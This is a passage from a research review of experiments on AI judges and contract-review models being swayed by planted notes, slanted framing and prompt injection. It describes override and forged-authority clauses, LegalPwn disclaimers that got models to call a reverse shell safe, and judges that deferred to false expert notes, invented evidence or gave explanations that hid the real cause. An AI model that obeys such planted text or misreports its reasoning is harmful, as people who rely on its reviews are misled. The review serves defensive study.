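Choi and colleagues hid praise in a urology paper, and almost every model review was favourable even though the praise contained no instructions. Other experiments isolate this kind of influence by adding a claim that has no bearing on the right answer, or retelling the same facts in one side's favour, and counting the verdicts that change. In some experiments a single sentence changed a third or more of the verdicts, while in others almost none changed.

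### A false note from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges that decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a software bug, moving records into a database or answering a question from the web. The judges could check the facts themselves by reading the record of the agent's work and using tools to inspect the results. The researchers then added one sentence to the judges' instructions, stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently determined that it was incomplete or, in other runs, complete.

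To reduce random variation, the researchers ran each judge three times on each item without a note and took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict, and again took the majority. Automatic tests, not another model, determined the correct answers. The flip rate here is the share of verdicts that were correct without the note and became wrong with it.

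| Model judge | Correct verdicts without the note | Overturned by the note | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. The last column is a worst case because it assumes that the note always points the wrong way. The rates also varied with the task, and the highest was for Qwen3 on database work, where the note overturned 36 of 47 correct verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 looks robust partly because the note overturned only 10 of its 393 correct verdicts on bug fixes, which it had written itself. On the three sets of tasks where the work came from various models, the note overturned 55 of its 264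 correct verdicts (21%).

Taking the majority of three runs doesn't remove all random variation, so some of these flips may be due to chance. A weaker note, from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought it might be incomplete, overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets, against 31% for the expert's note. Chance would affect both figures about equally, so most of the 31% must come from the wording.

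### Which claims have the most effect

In a further experiment on Sonnet 4.6 alone, Brown and colleagues varied one feature of the note at a time. They gave the judge failed work and a list of seven or nine possible error types, and asked which were present. They then measured how many of the originally unmarked types the judge marked after seeing the note.

The judge marked 65% of the remaining error types when a note stated that the errors were present, but only about 22% when a note asked it to verify whether they were. This gives some support to the view that persuasive wording is a greater danger than instructions. But a request to check is a mild instruction, so the comparison doesn't show that a claim has more effect than a planted order to reach a particular verdict.

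The claim's supposed source mattered less than how confidently the claim was worded. The judge marked 80% of the remaining types when the claim was attributed to a domain expert, 62% when it had no named source, and 38% when it was attributed to another language model. "Definitely" had almost three times the effect of "possibly". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler of the same length.

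Two other results suggest that a document's author would have less influence than the headline rates imply. The first is that in four of the five datasets, a note asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than a note asserting success. On web research, the rates were 53% for failure notes and 14% for success notes, and on computer terminal tasks they were 28% and 5%. Bug fixes were the exception, at 21% and 36%. An author usually wants approval and so would assert success, which means the lower rates are often the relevant ones.

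The second is that the claim's effect depended on its position. The judge marked 77% of the remaining types when the same claim was in the system prompt, 66% when it was in a user message, and 43% when it was in the record of the agent's work, which is the nearest equivalent to a document under review. Scattering the claim through the record 5 or 25 times didn't increase its effect.

Even a short label can change a model's verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached a label to each text and then swapped the labels. They set both models to give their most probable output, which removes most random variation. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert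 and the other to an unknown source, and 44% after the swap. Dates had a larger effect on GPT-4o, which chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% after the swap. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged stories, swapping the dates made a difference of only four percentage points.

Brown and colleagues cite *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 paper by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, among the studies in which appeals to authority inflated the scores model judges gave. Later results on invented references are more mixed, since Khurana and colleagues found that such references could also count against a statement.

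### How the judges went wrong

To find out why verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each judge's work with and without the note. They sorted the harmful flips into three types.

In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work. When the note was included, the judge again confirmed that all the records had arrived and described the evidence as strong, but it failed the work, writing that it deferred to the expert.

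In hallucination, the judge invents evidence or a requirement to justify the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed it by claiming, with no support in the task, that the real test probably looked in a different folder.

Under-investigation is when the judge stops checking at the first sign that the note is right. In one case, an agent was asked to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up 12 rows and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge queried the original tables, discovered the fabrication and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note that the work was complete, it stopped at the 12 rows and gave 95.

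Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful flips by Sonnet and 75% of those by Opus, while the two open models' errors were spread more evenly across the three types. These proportions are approximate because models sorted the errors into types, and Opus 4.7 decided when the panel split three ways.

A person who reads the judge's explanation could catch the first example, because the explanation says that the judge deferred. Explanations won't always disclose this. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, neither model's explanations ever mentioned a label. They cited the clarity or completeness of the text, even when swapping the labels would have changed the choice.

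Brown and colleagues also tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the note made a correct verdict wrong and how often it corrected a wrong one.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to any earlier review | 5% | 12% |
| Checking rules drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
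| Second pass to overturn unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

The simplest remedy worked best, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note it had to resist, and a more general warning would probably work less well. It also suppressed most of the useful corrections. That loss is smaller than it looks, because only about a third of the corrections across all four judges came from better investigation. In many of the others, the judge deferred and happened to be right, or read the same evidence differently. A contract reviewer could reasonably accept the loss for claims about earlier reviews, but not for statements about the contract's own terms.

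### Authority and framing in legal questions

*AFL-Law*, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, applies similar tests to 100 cases from the Indian Supreme Court. A model first gives a verdict on a neutral description of the case. It then receives the case with either an irrelevant expert opinion favouring one side or wording that favours one side. The expert opinion changed 37% of verdicts by Grok 4-3 and 33% by Llama 4. The rewording changed every verdict by Grok 4-20-R and 71% of those by GPT-5.4, rising to 76% when GPT-5.4 used more reasoning effort.

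The abstract of *AFL-Law* mentions no control for run-to-run variation, such as submitting the neutral description twice, so nobody can tell how many verdicts would have changed anyway. Chance could account for part of the 33% and 37% rates, but chance alone can't explain the 100% rate, because even a model that decided at random would sometimes repeat its first verdict. With 100 cases, the rise from 71% to 76% is five verdicts, which is too few to show that reasoning made GPT-5.4 more susceptible. The result is still evidence that reasoning doesn't eliminate the problem.

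Random variation is less of a concern in *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions in law, medicine and finance, because the models it tested always chose the most probable next token. Open models of up to 70 billion parameters achieved moderate average accuracy but near-zero consistency. A model could answer a question correctly and then fail when the framing changed, or when the same framing was worded differently. So part of the instability comes from any rewording, not just slanted wording, as Hwang and colleagues also found.

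Legal argument is a harder case because a judge is supposed to respond to it. In *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had some models argue legal cases before others and measured how much the result depended on which model was the advocate. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, where 50% would mean skill made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judging model. The contest covered 20 systems, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*.

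A longer paper on the same research, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the questions as ones on which legal experts are likely to disagree. Where the law is unsettled, a model may be right to favour the better argument, and win rates alone don't distinguish this from undue influence. Suttle told Legal Futures that "we cannot treat AI models in the legal domain as objective analysts". That conclusion applies more strongly to document review than to a trial, because the supplier's or applicant's text may be the only argument the model receives.

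Models are also vulnerable to false statements of the law. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (*Sycophants in the Courtroom*, 2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union legislation affects another, for example by repealing it. Models answered the questions from memory, then with the true text of the legislation, then with an altered text. The alterations changed dates, scope or the relationship between the laws, or added a tangent that suggested a wrong reading. No alteration stated the wrong answer outright, and the instructions allowed the model to disregard misleading text. The researchers ran a parallel test on medical questions.

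| Model | EU law: from memory | EU law: true text | EU law: altered text | Medicine: from memory | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 18.8% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Three of the models did worse than that on the altered legislation, so the text was leading them to wrong answers. But most of these alterations change the law as the model sees it, so they aren't irrelevant cues. A model that trusts the text in front of it over its own memory is doing what a contract reviewer should do with a contract. The results therefore show how much accuracy depends on the source being genuine, but not that models defer to irrelevant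 claims of authority.

In *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, models abandoned 62.1% of their initially correct answers when a user kept challenging them, across 6,305 exchanges on legal questions, some of them about contract clauses. This is the highest figure in this area, and it needs the most caution because a contract can't reply to the model's first answer, and Shapira and colleagues found that models defer less to a neutral third party than to a user. The more useful finding for document review is that resistance to one kind of pressure doesn't carry over to another. The model that best resisted a user claiming to be an attorney still changed its answer on 70.7% of items when the user simply disagreed.

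### Experiments that found almost no effect

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether emotional stories influence decisions governed by explicit rules. In one scenario, a homeowner applies to refinance a mortgage with a credit score of 672, and the rules require 680. They added either a vivid account of hardship and danger or a neutral passage of about the same length about something like a botanical garden. Neither passage changes the score, so the answer should be no in both cases. In a third version, they raised the score to 700, which should change the answer to yes.

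The study used nine such scenarios, about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, and ran eight models 20 times on each version. Across all the models, the emotional story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Only 2.9% of matched pairs of decisions differed, about equally in each direction. The models responded correctly to changed evidence 82% of the time, and 97% to 100% of the time in most of the loan and triage scenarios, so they weren't just giving the same answer regardless of the evidence.

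This result might only reflect the models' instructions, which told them to disregard personal stories. Chun and Elkins therefore removed that instruction and placed the story among the facts of the case. Approvals rose by 2.4 points, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to +5.8. This is consistent with no effect or with a rise of several points, which could matter to an institution with thousands of applications. In an additional set of immigration cases, approvals showed a small but detectable rise of 0.8 points overall, and 6.1 points for Llama 3 8B, the most affected model.

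People do worse on comparable tasks. Chun and Elkins cite a review of 48 studies in which jurors continued to use evidence they had been told to disregard. On Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, the jurors' effect was between 0.30 and 0.45, while the models' was 0.003. No people took part in the new experiment, so the comparison between jurors and models is indirect.

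*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) provides a direct comparison for one legal case. It repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided an appeal by a man convicted of aiding war crimes. Half the judges read about a remorseful defendant who had worked for reconciliation after the war, and half about one who mocked the tribunal. The precedent they received also varied, favouring either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant's character was meant to be irrelevant to the legal question, but the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic man's conviction, and they didn't respond reliably to the precedent.

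GPT-4o did the opposite. In 100 decisions it followed the precedent more often than not, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. Telling it that real judges take sympathy into account didn't change this. Law students had behaved similarly in an earlier experiment, which Posner and Saran take as a reason to doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge. They argue that experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule for good reasons. Document review is a simpler case, because a company that asks whether a contract contains a measurable commitment doesn't want the answer to depend on the supplier's character.

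Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models, and not all of them resisted. Four of these models could take in all the documents at full length, and each was run at two settings for randomness. Three of these eight runs showed the human judges' bias towards the sympathetic defendant, two with Llama 4 Scout and one with GPT-4.1. One run with Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse bias, and the other four showed none. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle signs of sympathy because it had received summaries of the longest documents. This explanation is doubtful because those signs were only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

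### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the studies used different kinds of cue. A hardship story gives a reason to favour a different answer. An expert's note states the answer, as did Kumar and Chopra's notes from a "verified source", which reversed many correct answers. Chun and Elkins provide some support for this explanation. When they inserted a direct order to approve the application into the same scenarios in which stories had no effect, seven of the eight models complied, and the order shifted decisions by 51 points.

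They also had another model write more forceful stories, some of which appealed to authority or social pressure. These changed the approval rate by only 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −6.9 to +7.3. The reported flip rate, however, was 42%, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary stories, so the changes must have gone in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The small average change therefore isn't good evidence against the explanation, and it doesn't show that individual decisions were stable in that test.

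Position also explains part of the difference. Brown and colleagues put their main note in the system prompt, which normally holds trustworthy information about the model's task. Moving the claim into the material under review cut its effect almost in half but left it substantial. Chun and Elkins mixed the story with the facts, with no visual separation, and found at most a small effect. Position therefore matters less than what the cue asserts, since a cue can have a substantial effect outside the system prompt and little effect even in a prominent place.

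How far a rule settles the case also matters. An applicant with a score of 672 falls short of a minimum of 680 however they describe it. Chun and Elkins used three scenarios with no clear answer. In the one that turned on whether a student had made "substantial progress", verdicts shifted by 8.2 points in favour of the emotional story, though the confidence interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose open legal questions, and the advocate's skill mattered a great deal. Marioriyad and colleagues compared pairs of texts and found that whether the author was a person or a language model also mattered more for short stories than for factual answers.

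However, a definite answer isn't enough to protect a verdict. Brown's judges were given database tasks whose answers a simple query could confirm, and they still lost between 26% and 77% of their correct verdicts. The difference may be that a loan rule specifies which number decides the case, while a judge of completed work has to decide which checks are sufficient, so an expert's note can suggest that it has missed something. If so, a narrow question protects a review mainly by specifying what would count as an answer.

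No experiment has varied the type of cue, its position and the clarity of the rule together, so their relative importance is uncertain. These studies also do not isolate the mildest form of semantic priming, such as a clause whose own text describes it as balanced. Even Brown's weakest note included a comment on the verdict, and the legal framing in *AFL-Law* covered the whole description of a case.

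### When longer reasoning helps

Brown and colleagues found that longer investigations were associated with fewer errors caused by the note in only two of their four judges. When GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 took more steps, the note overturned correct verdicts less often (correlations of −0.27 and −0.12), as would be expected if a model used the extra time to compare the claim with the evidence. For Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned correct verdicts more often in longer investigations (+0.21 and +0.23).

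These correlations are weak, and they don't show that investigation caused the flips, because the judges determined how many steps they took. A difficult item could both require more steps and leave more room for doubt, and a judge might also work longer to reconcile the note with its own findings. Testing whether reasoning has an effect requires setting the amount in advance. *AFL-Law* did this with GPT-5.4 and found no clear benefit against framing. More reasoning made the model's verdicts more consistent between English and Chinese or Spanish versions of a case, but not between English and Hindi versions.

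Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models and models trained to reason are more easily misled by altered legal texts. In their EU law tests, the small Llama model did keep more correct answers than the two GPT-OSS reasoning models. But with altered medical texts, the GPT-OSS models answered more than half the questions correctly and Llama only 12%. The researchers suggest that models know medicine better than EU legislation, which would give a reasoning model something to check the text against. The models also have different makers and training, so reasoning may not explain the results in either subject.

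Reasoning had little to improve in the loan, grading and triage scenarios. Chun and Elkins tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found no significant effect of emotional stories, although the sample was small and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek R1's written reasoning mentioned the story every time and dismissed it as irrelevant before applying the rule. Reasoning did not protect against hidden instructions, which raised o3's ratings more than GPT-4o's.

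Extra work helped Brown's judges when they lacked a piece of evidence that further searching could supply. One agent falsely stated that a director's published list of favourite films included a certain title, and the web page with the list was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed the statement was plausible and passed the work. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film wasn't listed and correctly failed the agent. The judge that confirmed all 200 customer records and then deferred to the expert already had the evidence it needed, so more searching would not have corrected its verdict.

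## What the evidence shows about contract review

Most experiments on planted text have used scientific papers, student essays or records of an AI agent's work. Contracts differ from these, mostly in ways that make an error more likely or more serious.

A supplier may well profit when the customer overlooks a contract term, because the term binds the customer after signing. A scientist who submits a paper wants a good review, but doesn't usually profit at the reviewer's expense. An extra command also attracts less attention in a contract than in an essay, and contracts can be very long. Heimann and colleagues worked with a private collection of 683 commercial contracts and a public one of 510. The median contract in each had a little over 6,000 tokens, but the longest had more than 182,000, about as many as a long book.

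A model that misses one weakness can do more harm when reviewing a contract than when marking an essay, where the mark may be only slightly too high, because a single clause can determine what a contract is worth. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites an American case, *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which the contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, a promise not to claim indirect losses such as lost profits. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

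Missing a clause that is present can also be expensive. Artificial Lawyer's *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review* (2025) discusses AI tools that missed a most-favoured-nation clause in a 79-page services agreement. Such a clause entitles a customer to terms as good as any other customer gets. The article also tests a rival tool from Zuva, so it isn't a neutral comparison, but its claim that missing this clause could change the value of a deal is correct.

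### Classes of planted text

Heimann and colleagues wrote twelve passages that a counterparty might add to a contract. Nine give the reviewing model an instruction, and the other three are scope claims, which contain no instruction. Each passage is a template, and the researchers fill in a subject, such as service levels, and usually a false answer. Most are meant to make the model answer "false" or leave the answer blank.

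| Class (number of passages) | What the planted text does | Result it seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct override (2) | Tells the model to drop its instructions and give a set answer | "False" or a blank |
| Forged authority (2) | Imitates a message from the review system, or the markers around the document | "False" |
| Drafting note (1) | Poses as an editor's comment that someone forgot to delete | "False" |
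| Operative clause (2) | Gives the instruction in the form of an ordinary contract term | "False" or a blank |
| Sole source (1) | Names itself as the only passage to cite on the subject | A citation to the planted text |
| Scope directive (1) | Tells the reader to leave the subject out of the results | A blank |
| Scope claim (3) | States that lawyers have settled the question, or that the terms are in another document | "False" or a blank |

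The direct overrides resemble the blunt commands that people hid in research papers in 2025. Heimann and colleagues consider the operative clause more realistic, because someone drafting a contract would naturally use that form. An attacker who uses a drafting note can deny any bad intent, since lawyers do leave such notes in contracts by accident. A note left by accident could also mislead a model.

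The sole-source clause interferes with the lawyer's check, even though it doesn't specify an answer. If the model follows it, the model cites the planted clause instead of the one that sets the service level.

An instruction and a scope claim may differ very little. In one passage, the researchers tell the reader to omit the service-level terms from any summary. In another, they say only that those terms are in a separate letter and excluded from review. A model that treated the second passage as true could give the same blank answer as a model that followed the first.

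The taxonomy has no class for text hidden by formatting, false statements that don't claim the question is already settled, or favourable descriptions. It therefore covers much of what worries supporters of the first view, but only part of what worries supporters of the second.

### One uptime clause and three additions

Suppose again that page 12 of a supplier's contract guarantees 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. The customer uses software to check whether the contract contains measurable service-level commitments, and the right answer is "true".

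A supplier is more likely to benefit from the answer "false" after signing than before. Many companies keep a database of what their contracts provide, and a customer whose database lists no uptime guarantee may not claim the refund it is owed after an outage. Before signing, a customer who thinks the guarantee is missing might ask for a better one, so a supplier would more often want the opposite error, in which the model classifies a vague promise of good service as a measurable commitment. The twelve passages don't test for that error.

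Suppose the supplier adds an operative clause on page 40 that directs any AI reviewer to record that the contract has no service-level commitments. The model may interpret page 12 correctly and still answer "false", because it treats the clause as part of its task. A lawyer who read page 40 would almost certainly notice the clause, because ordinary contract terms don't contain instructions for software. But it may go unnoticed if the company bought the software so that nobody had to read page 40.

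Suppose page 40 instead contains a scope claim, the false report from the earlier example that both sides' lawyers had reviewed the service terms and found no commitments. The model now has conflicting evidence, and the false report matches the wording of the question more closely than the uptime clause does. The model might answer "false" and explain that page 12 merely describes a target. A lawyer skimming the contract could easily pass over the false report, because it resembles the acknowledgements found in many agreements. But the customer's own lawyer, unlike the model, knows whether the review took place.

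A favourable description might say that the supplier offers industry-leading reliability and a fair approach to service. Any influence on the true-or-false answer would probably be towards "true", the correct answer. The description could matter more if the lawyer asked whether the guarantee was adequate. For example, the uptime clause might exclude all scheduled maintenance, and a model influenced by the description might treat this as a minor detail. A lawyer would ignore the description as sales talk. This is a reasonable concern because irrelevant claims and framing have changed verdicts in some other settings, but nobody has tested it on such a clause.

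The operative clause and the scope claim also raise a legal problem, because a supplier could later argue that the parties had agreed to page 40 and that it overrides page 12. The argument might fail, but the customer would want to know about the conflict before signing. The most useful output would therefore quote both passages and report that they conflict, which a database field that accepts only "true" or "false" cannot record.

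### What researchers have measured

Heimann and colleagues measured whether screening software could detect the planted passages and found existing software unreliable on contracts. A passage that the software misses may still fail to fool the reviewing model. They didn't ask a reviewing model the service-level question and count the wrong answers, so their results don't show how often any of the passages would fool it.

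All three researchers work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Their private collection is realistic because it comes from a review system in commercial use. They repeated their main tests on the public contracts, so others can check that part of the work.

There appears to be no published study of how often planted instructions or scope claims change a model's answers about contracts, and no documented case of either being used in a real deal. The public cases involve court filings. Daily Jus' *Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one from a Brazilian labour court in May 2026, and Kancelaria Skarbiec's *How hidden phrases in legal documents can manipulate AI review* describes one from Connecticut that August. The lack of known cases from deals is only weak evidence that nobody has tried this in one, since court proceedings are often public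 and commercial contracts are usually confidential.

The closest measurements come from other documents that suppliers write. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on six tasks that involved turning industrial documents into structured records. In the procurement task, the model read a vendor's offer and recorded how far it complied with the buyer's request. The researchers planted text either inside the document or at the end of the user's prompt, and it had its intended effect in 62.8% of the procurement trials. Across all six tasks, the planted text worked 57.0% of the time in the document, which is the only place a supplier controls, and 73.2% of the time in the prompt.

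Success rates varied widely with the model and the kind of text planted. Planted text succeeded in 89.7% of trials with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, in 55.8% with GPT-4o and in 10.7% with a version of Claude Sonnet. Instructions that openly tried to override the task never worked on Claude, but false information worked 45% of the time on Claude and every time on GPT-4o.

This gives some support to the view that planted commands aren't the main danger, but the text did more than state something false. According to Watson and colleagues, it told the model that some information was incorrect and needed to be changed, which they think looks like a normal request. It also looks like a contract amendment, which a reviewer can't simply ignore.

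The rates may not carry over to the service-level question. Models generated the test documents from templates, though the researchers reviewed and corrected them. Three of the five models tested were small open ones, and the paper gives two different version numbers for the Claude model. Watson and colleagues didn't check whether the models' output was correct when there was no attack. They counted an attack as successful if a program found signs of the planted text in the output, so a model asked to copy facts from a vendor's offer might count as compromised for accurately copying a false one. In the uptime example, the document still contains the true clause on page 12, which conflicts with the planted text.

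One demonstration did change answers about a contract, without using instructions or persuasion. *Noroboto*, an article by the legal software maker Tritium, describes a confidentiality agreement that named Maryland law on the page but Delaware law in the text that software reads. Every platform tested reported Delaware when given the Word version, and most did so with the PDF. Another version disguised the fact that the confidentiality duties extended to successors, meaning anyone who later takes over a party's rights. Some platforms, especially cheaper ones, answered a direct question about this incorrectly.

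Tritium doesn't report how many platforms or attempts the tests involved, so they establish only that the method can work. The leading models did better when the entire document was made unreadable to software, because they detected the problem and read an image of the page. The article suggests that little would prompt a model to do this when the text looks normal. If so, a small alteration is more dangerous than a large one. A supplier could use the same method to make a contract show 99% uptime to a lawyer and 99.9% to the software. The model would correctly report the text it received, so training it to resist instructions wouldn't help. Comparing the text with an image of the page would.

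### What LegalPwn tested

In 2025, the security company Pangea described LegalPwn, an attack that uses fake legal notices. Pangea's *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections* is about computer code, although the attack's name and the notices make it sound like evidence about contracts.

The researchers gave 12 models a program containing a reverse shell, which lets an attacker control the computer that runs it. In the first test, they added a code comment with instructions to call the code safe and not mention the reverse shell. Every model reported the danger anyway. The researchers then put the same instructions inside imitation legal text, such as a copyright warning or a confidentiality notice, and several models called the code safe.

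Telling the models to act as code reviewers and warn about vulnerabilities had mixed results, and some models did worse than before. A stronger instruction, to put safety first even if the user asked otherwise, stopped all but one attack. Pangea then tried a more elaborate payload, and GPT-4o followed it even with the stronger instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 resisted every attack. The method also worked on programming tools. According to TechTalks' *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety*, Google's command-line assistant described the malicious program as a safe calculator.

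The models Pangea tested reviewed code, not contracts. A copyright notice has no bearing on whether code is dangerous, so a model could have ignored all the legal text and still answered correctly, whereas a contract reviewer has to consider that text. The notices also looked out of place in a program, while an operative clause planted deep in a contract would be surrounded by similar clauses. A model might therefore find the clause harder to recognise, but Pangea's results can't show whether it would.

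Pangea's tests don't show that the legal language made the attack work. The notices also told the models to conceal them and follow the hidden steps, which the plain comment didn't do. To isolate the effect of the legal language, Pangea would have needed to compare the notices with equally long and forceful text in another style. It reports each test as a success or a failure, not as a rate over repeated attempts. Pangea also sells a guard that it says detected every attack.

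The study shows that an instruction may fail in plain wording but succeed in official-looking wording. This is a good reason to test operative clauses on models that review contracts, not only on guards.

### Misreading without an attack

Researchers studying planted text in contracts would also need to know how often models misread contracts without it. The CLAUSE benchmark, by Roy Choudhury and colleagues, provides some evidence. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to insert flaws into contracts from two public collections, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. The flaws included ambiguous wording, missing terms, misused definitions, broken cross-references and contradictions. Some conflicted with the law, and others with another part of the contract, as would happen if page 12 guaranteed 99.9% uptime and a schedule guaranteed 99%.

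In the first test, models received original and altered contracts and had to say whether there were any discrepancies. The table gives the range of results across the ten kinds of flaw and both collections.

| Model | Correct answers | Altered contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25%–36% | 47%–95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46%–56% | 63%–94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32%–50% | 90%–99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9%–41% | 7%–72% |

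Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly all the altered contracts, but only because it answered "yes" almost every time. Judging by the published figures, it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts in the CUAD collection, so a lawyer would learn almost nothing from its warnings.

The scores probably exaggerate how badly the models read. The originals were real contracts, which contain mistakes, so some of the "wrong" warnings may have been right. Asking about any discrepancy is also much broader than asking about uptime. The models are now old and three of them were never among the strongest, so current models may do much better. The flaws themselves are also somewhat uncertain. Three language-technology researchers, not lawyers, checked a sample and accepted 98.6% of it. The paper describes this sample as a quarter of the data but gives its size as 13,275 flaws, more than half of the total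 in its own table.

In later tests, the models had to find and explain the flaws. Other models scored the explanations mostly around 4 out of 5 for clarity but no higher than 2.6 for completeness, so a lawyer could easily mistake a clear explanation for a thorough one. When a flaw conflicted with the law, the tested models named the right law less than 14% of the time. Showing them a worked example made them miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms.

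Missing terms were especially difficult for some models to detect. In the smaller collection, Llama 3.3 flagged only 14.5% of the contracts that lacked something the law required. A supplier that wants to avoid a commitment can leave it out of the contract, which gives a guard no planted text to detect.

Models may also answer partly from what such contracts usually provide. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), models had to predict a missing clause. People did much better than the models on one question, and the study suggests that the models gave too much weight to a section on prices. When the models had only the contract's title, their answers seemed to reflect general expectations about contracts. For an unusual deal involving an artist, they did barely better than chance with the title alone and reached 82% with the whole contract, so they were using the text when they had it. But a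 correct answer about a standard agreement doesn't prove that the model read the relevant clause. A model could report an uptime guarantee because software contracts often have one.

These errors make it harder to measure an attack's effect. If a model wrongly answers "false" for 5% of contracts with an uptime guarantee, and for 8% after someone adds a scope claim, the claim accounts for only about three percentage points. Researchers would need many contracts and repeated runs of each version to measure such a small effect. They would also need a harmless addition of similar length for comparison, because extra text alone may change some answers. Heimann and colleagues used an ordinary notices clause for this purpose in their detection tests, and it would also work in a test of changed answers.

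### When one error enters a due diligence report

Due diligence is the investigation a buyer makes before acquiring a company. The buyer's lawyers may have to check hundreds or thousands of contracts, so they have a strong reason to use a model. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026) warns that relying entirely on AI for this review could lead to disputes after the sale, including claims of fraud or a loss in the business's value.

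Suppose the company for sale is the supplier in the earlier example, and the buyer wants to know how much it could owe its customers after an outage. A model reads each customer contract and records whether it guarantees a level of uptime. Another step collects the answers in a table, and a model summarizes the table. If the first model wrongly records "false" for one large customer, the list of contracts with guarantees omits that customer, and the summary understates the risk. The buyer may then offer too high a price or fail to ask the seller for protection against claims over outages.

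The error becomes harder to find at each step. A lawyer with the contract open can turn to page 12, but someone who reads only the summary sees a total and has no reason to suspect that it omits a contract. A second model that checks the summary against the table will find that they agree. The most useful check is to read the contracts themselves, including a sample of those in which the model found nothing.

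If 300 contracts contain a guarantee and the model misses 2% of them, it will leave six off the list on average. These would usually be different sorts of contract, and the total might still be roughly right. A planted sentence could do more damage if it was in the company's standard form, because it would appear in every contract based on that form, and a susceptible model might make the same mistake in all of them. This could happen even if the supplier wrote the sentence years earlier to mislead its customers, with no sale in mind.

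A search can also miss contracts before a model reads them. *The Contract That Could Get You Fired*, by Alexios vdSK, demonstrates this with ten contracts, four of them under Delaware law. One of the four displayed the word "Delaware" normally but stored it differently in the underlying text. A search for "Delaware" returned only the other three, with no warning that one was missing. A person or a model could have read the fourth contract correctly, but a system that relied on this search would not have passed it on.

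A search can fail in the same way without an attacker. Heimann and colleagues examined 120 contracts from each of their two collections and found words split by stray spaces in 90% of the contracts in one sample and all of those in the other. An exact search for "Government" would miss "Govern ment". Artificial Lawyer points out that the files in real due diligence are often badly scanned or inconsistently formatted, so reviewing them is harder than a test on a few clean documents would suggest.

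## Can planted text be detected without flagging ordinary contracts?

A company that reviews contracts with a language model can first screen each file for prompt injection, usually with a separate classifier called a guard. Guards are small and need little compute, but they can miss tampered documents or flag clean ones. Recall is the share of tampered documents a guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean documents it flags. It is hard to keep both errors low with contracts because ordinary clauses are full of commands.

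### Eleven guards on real contracts

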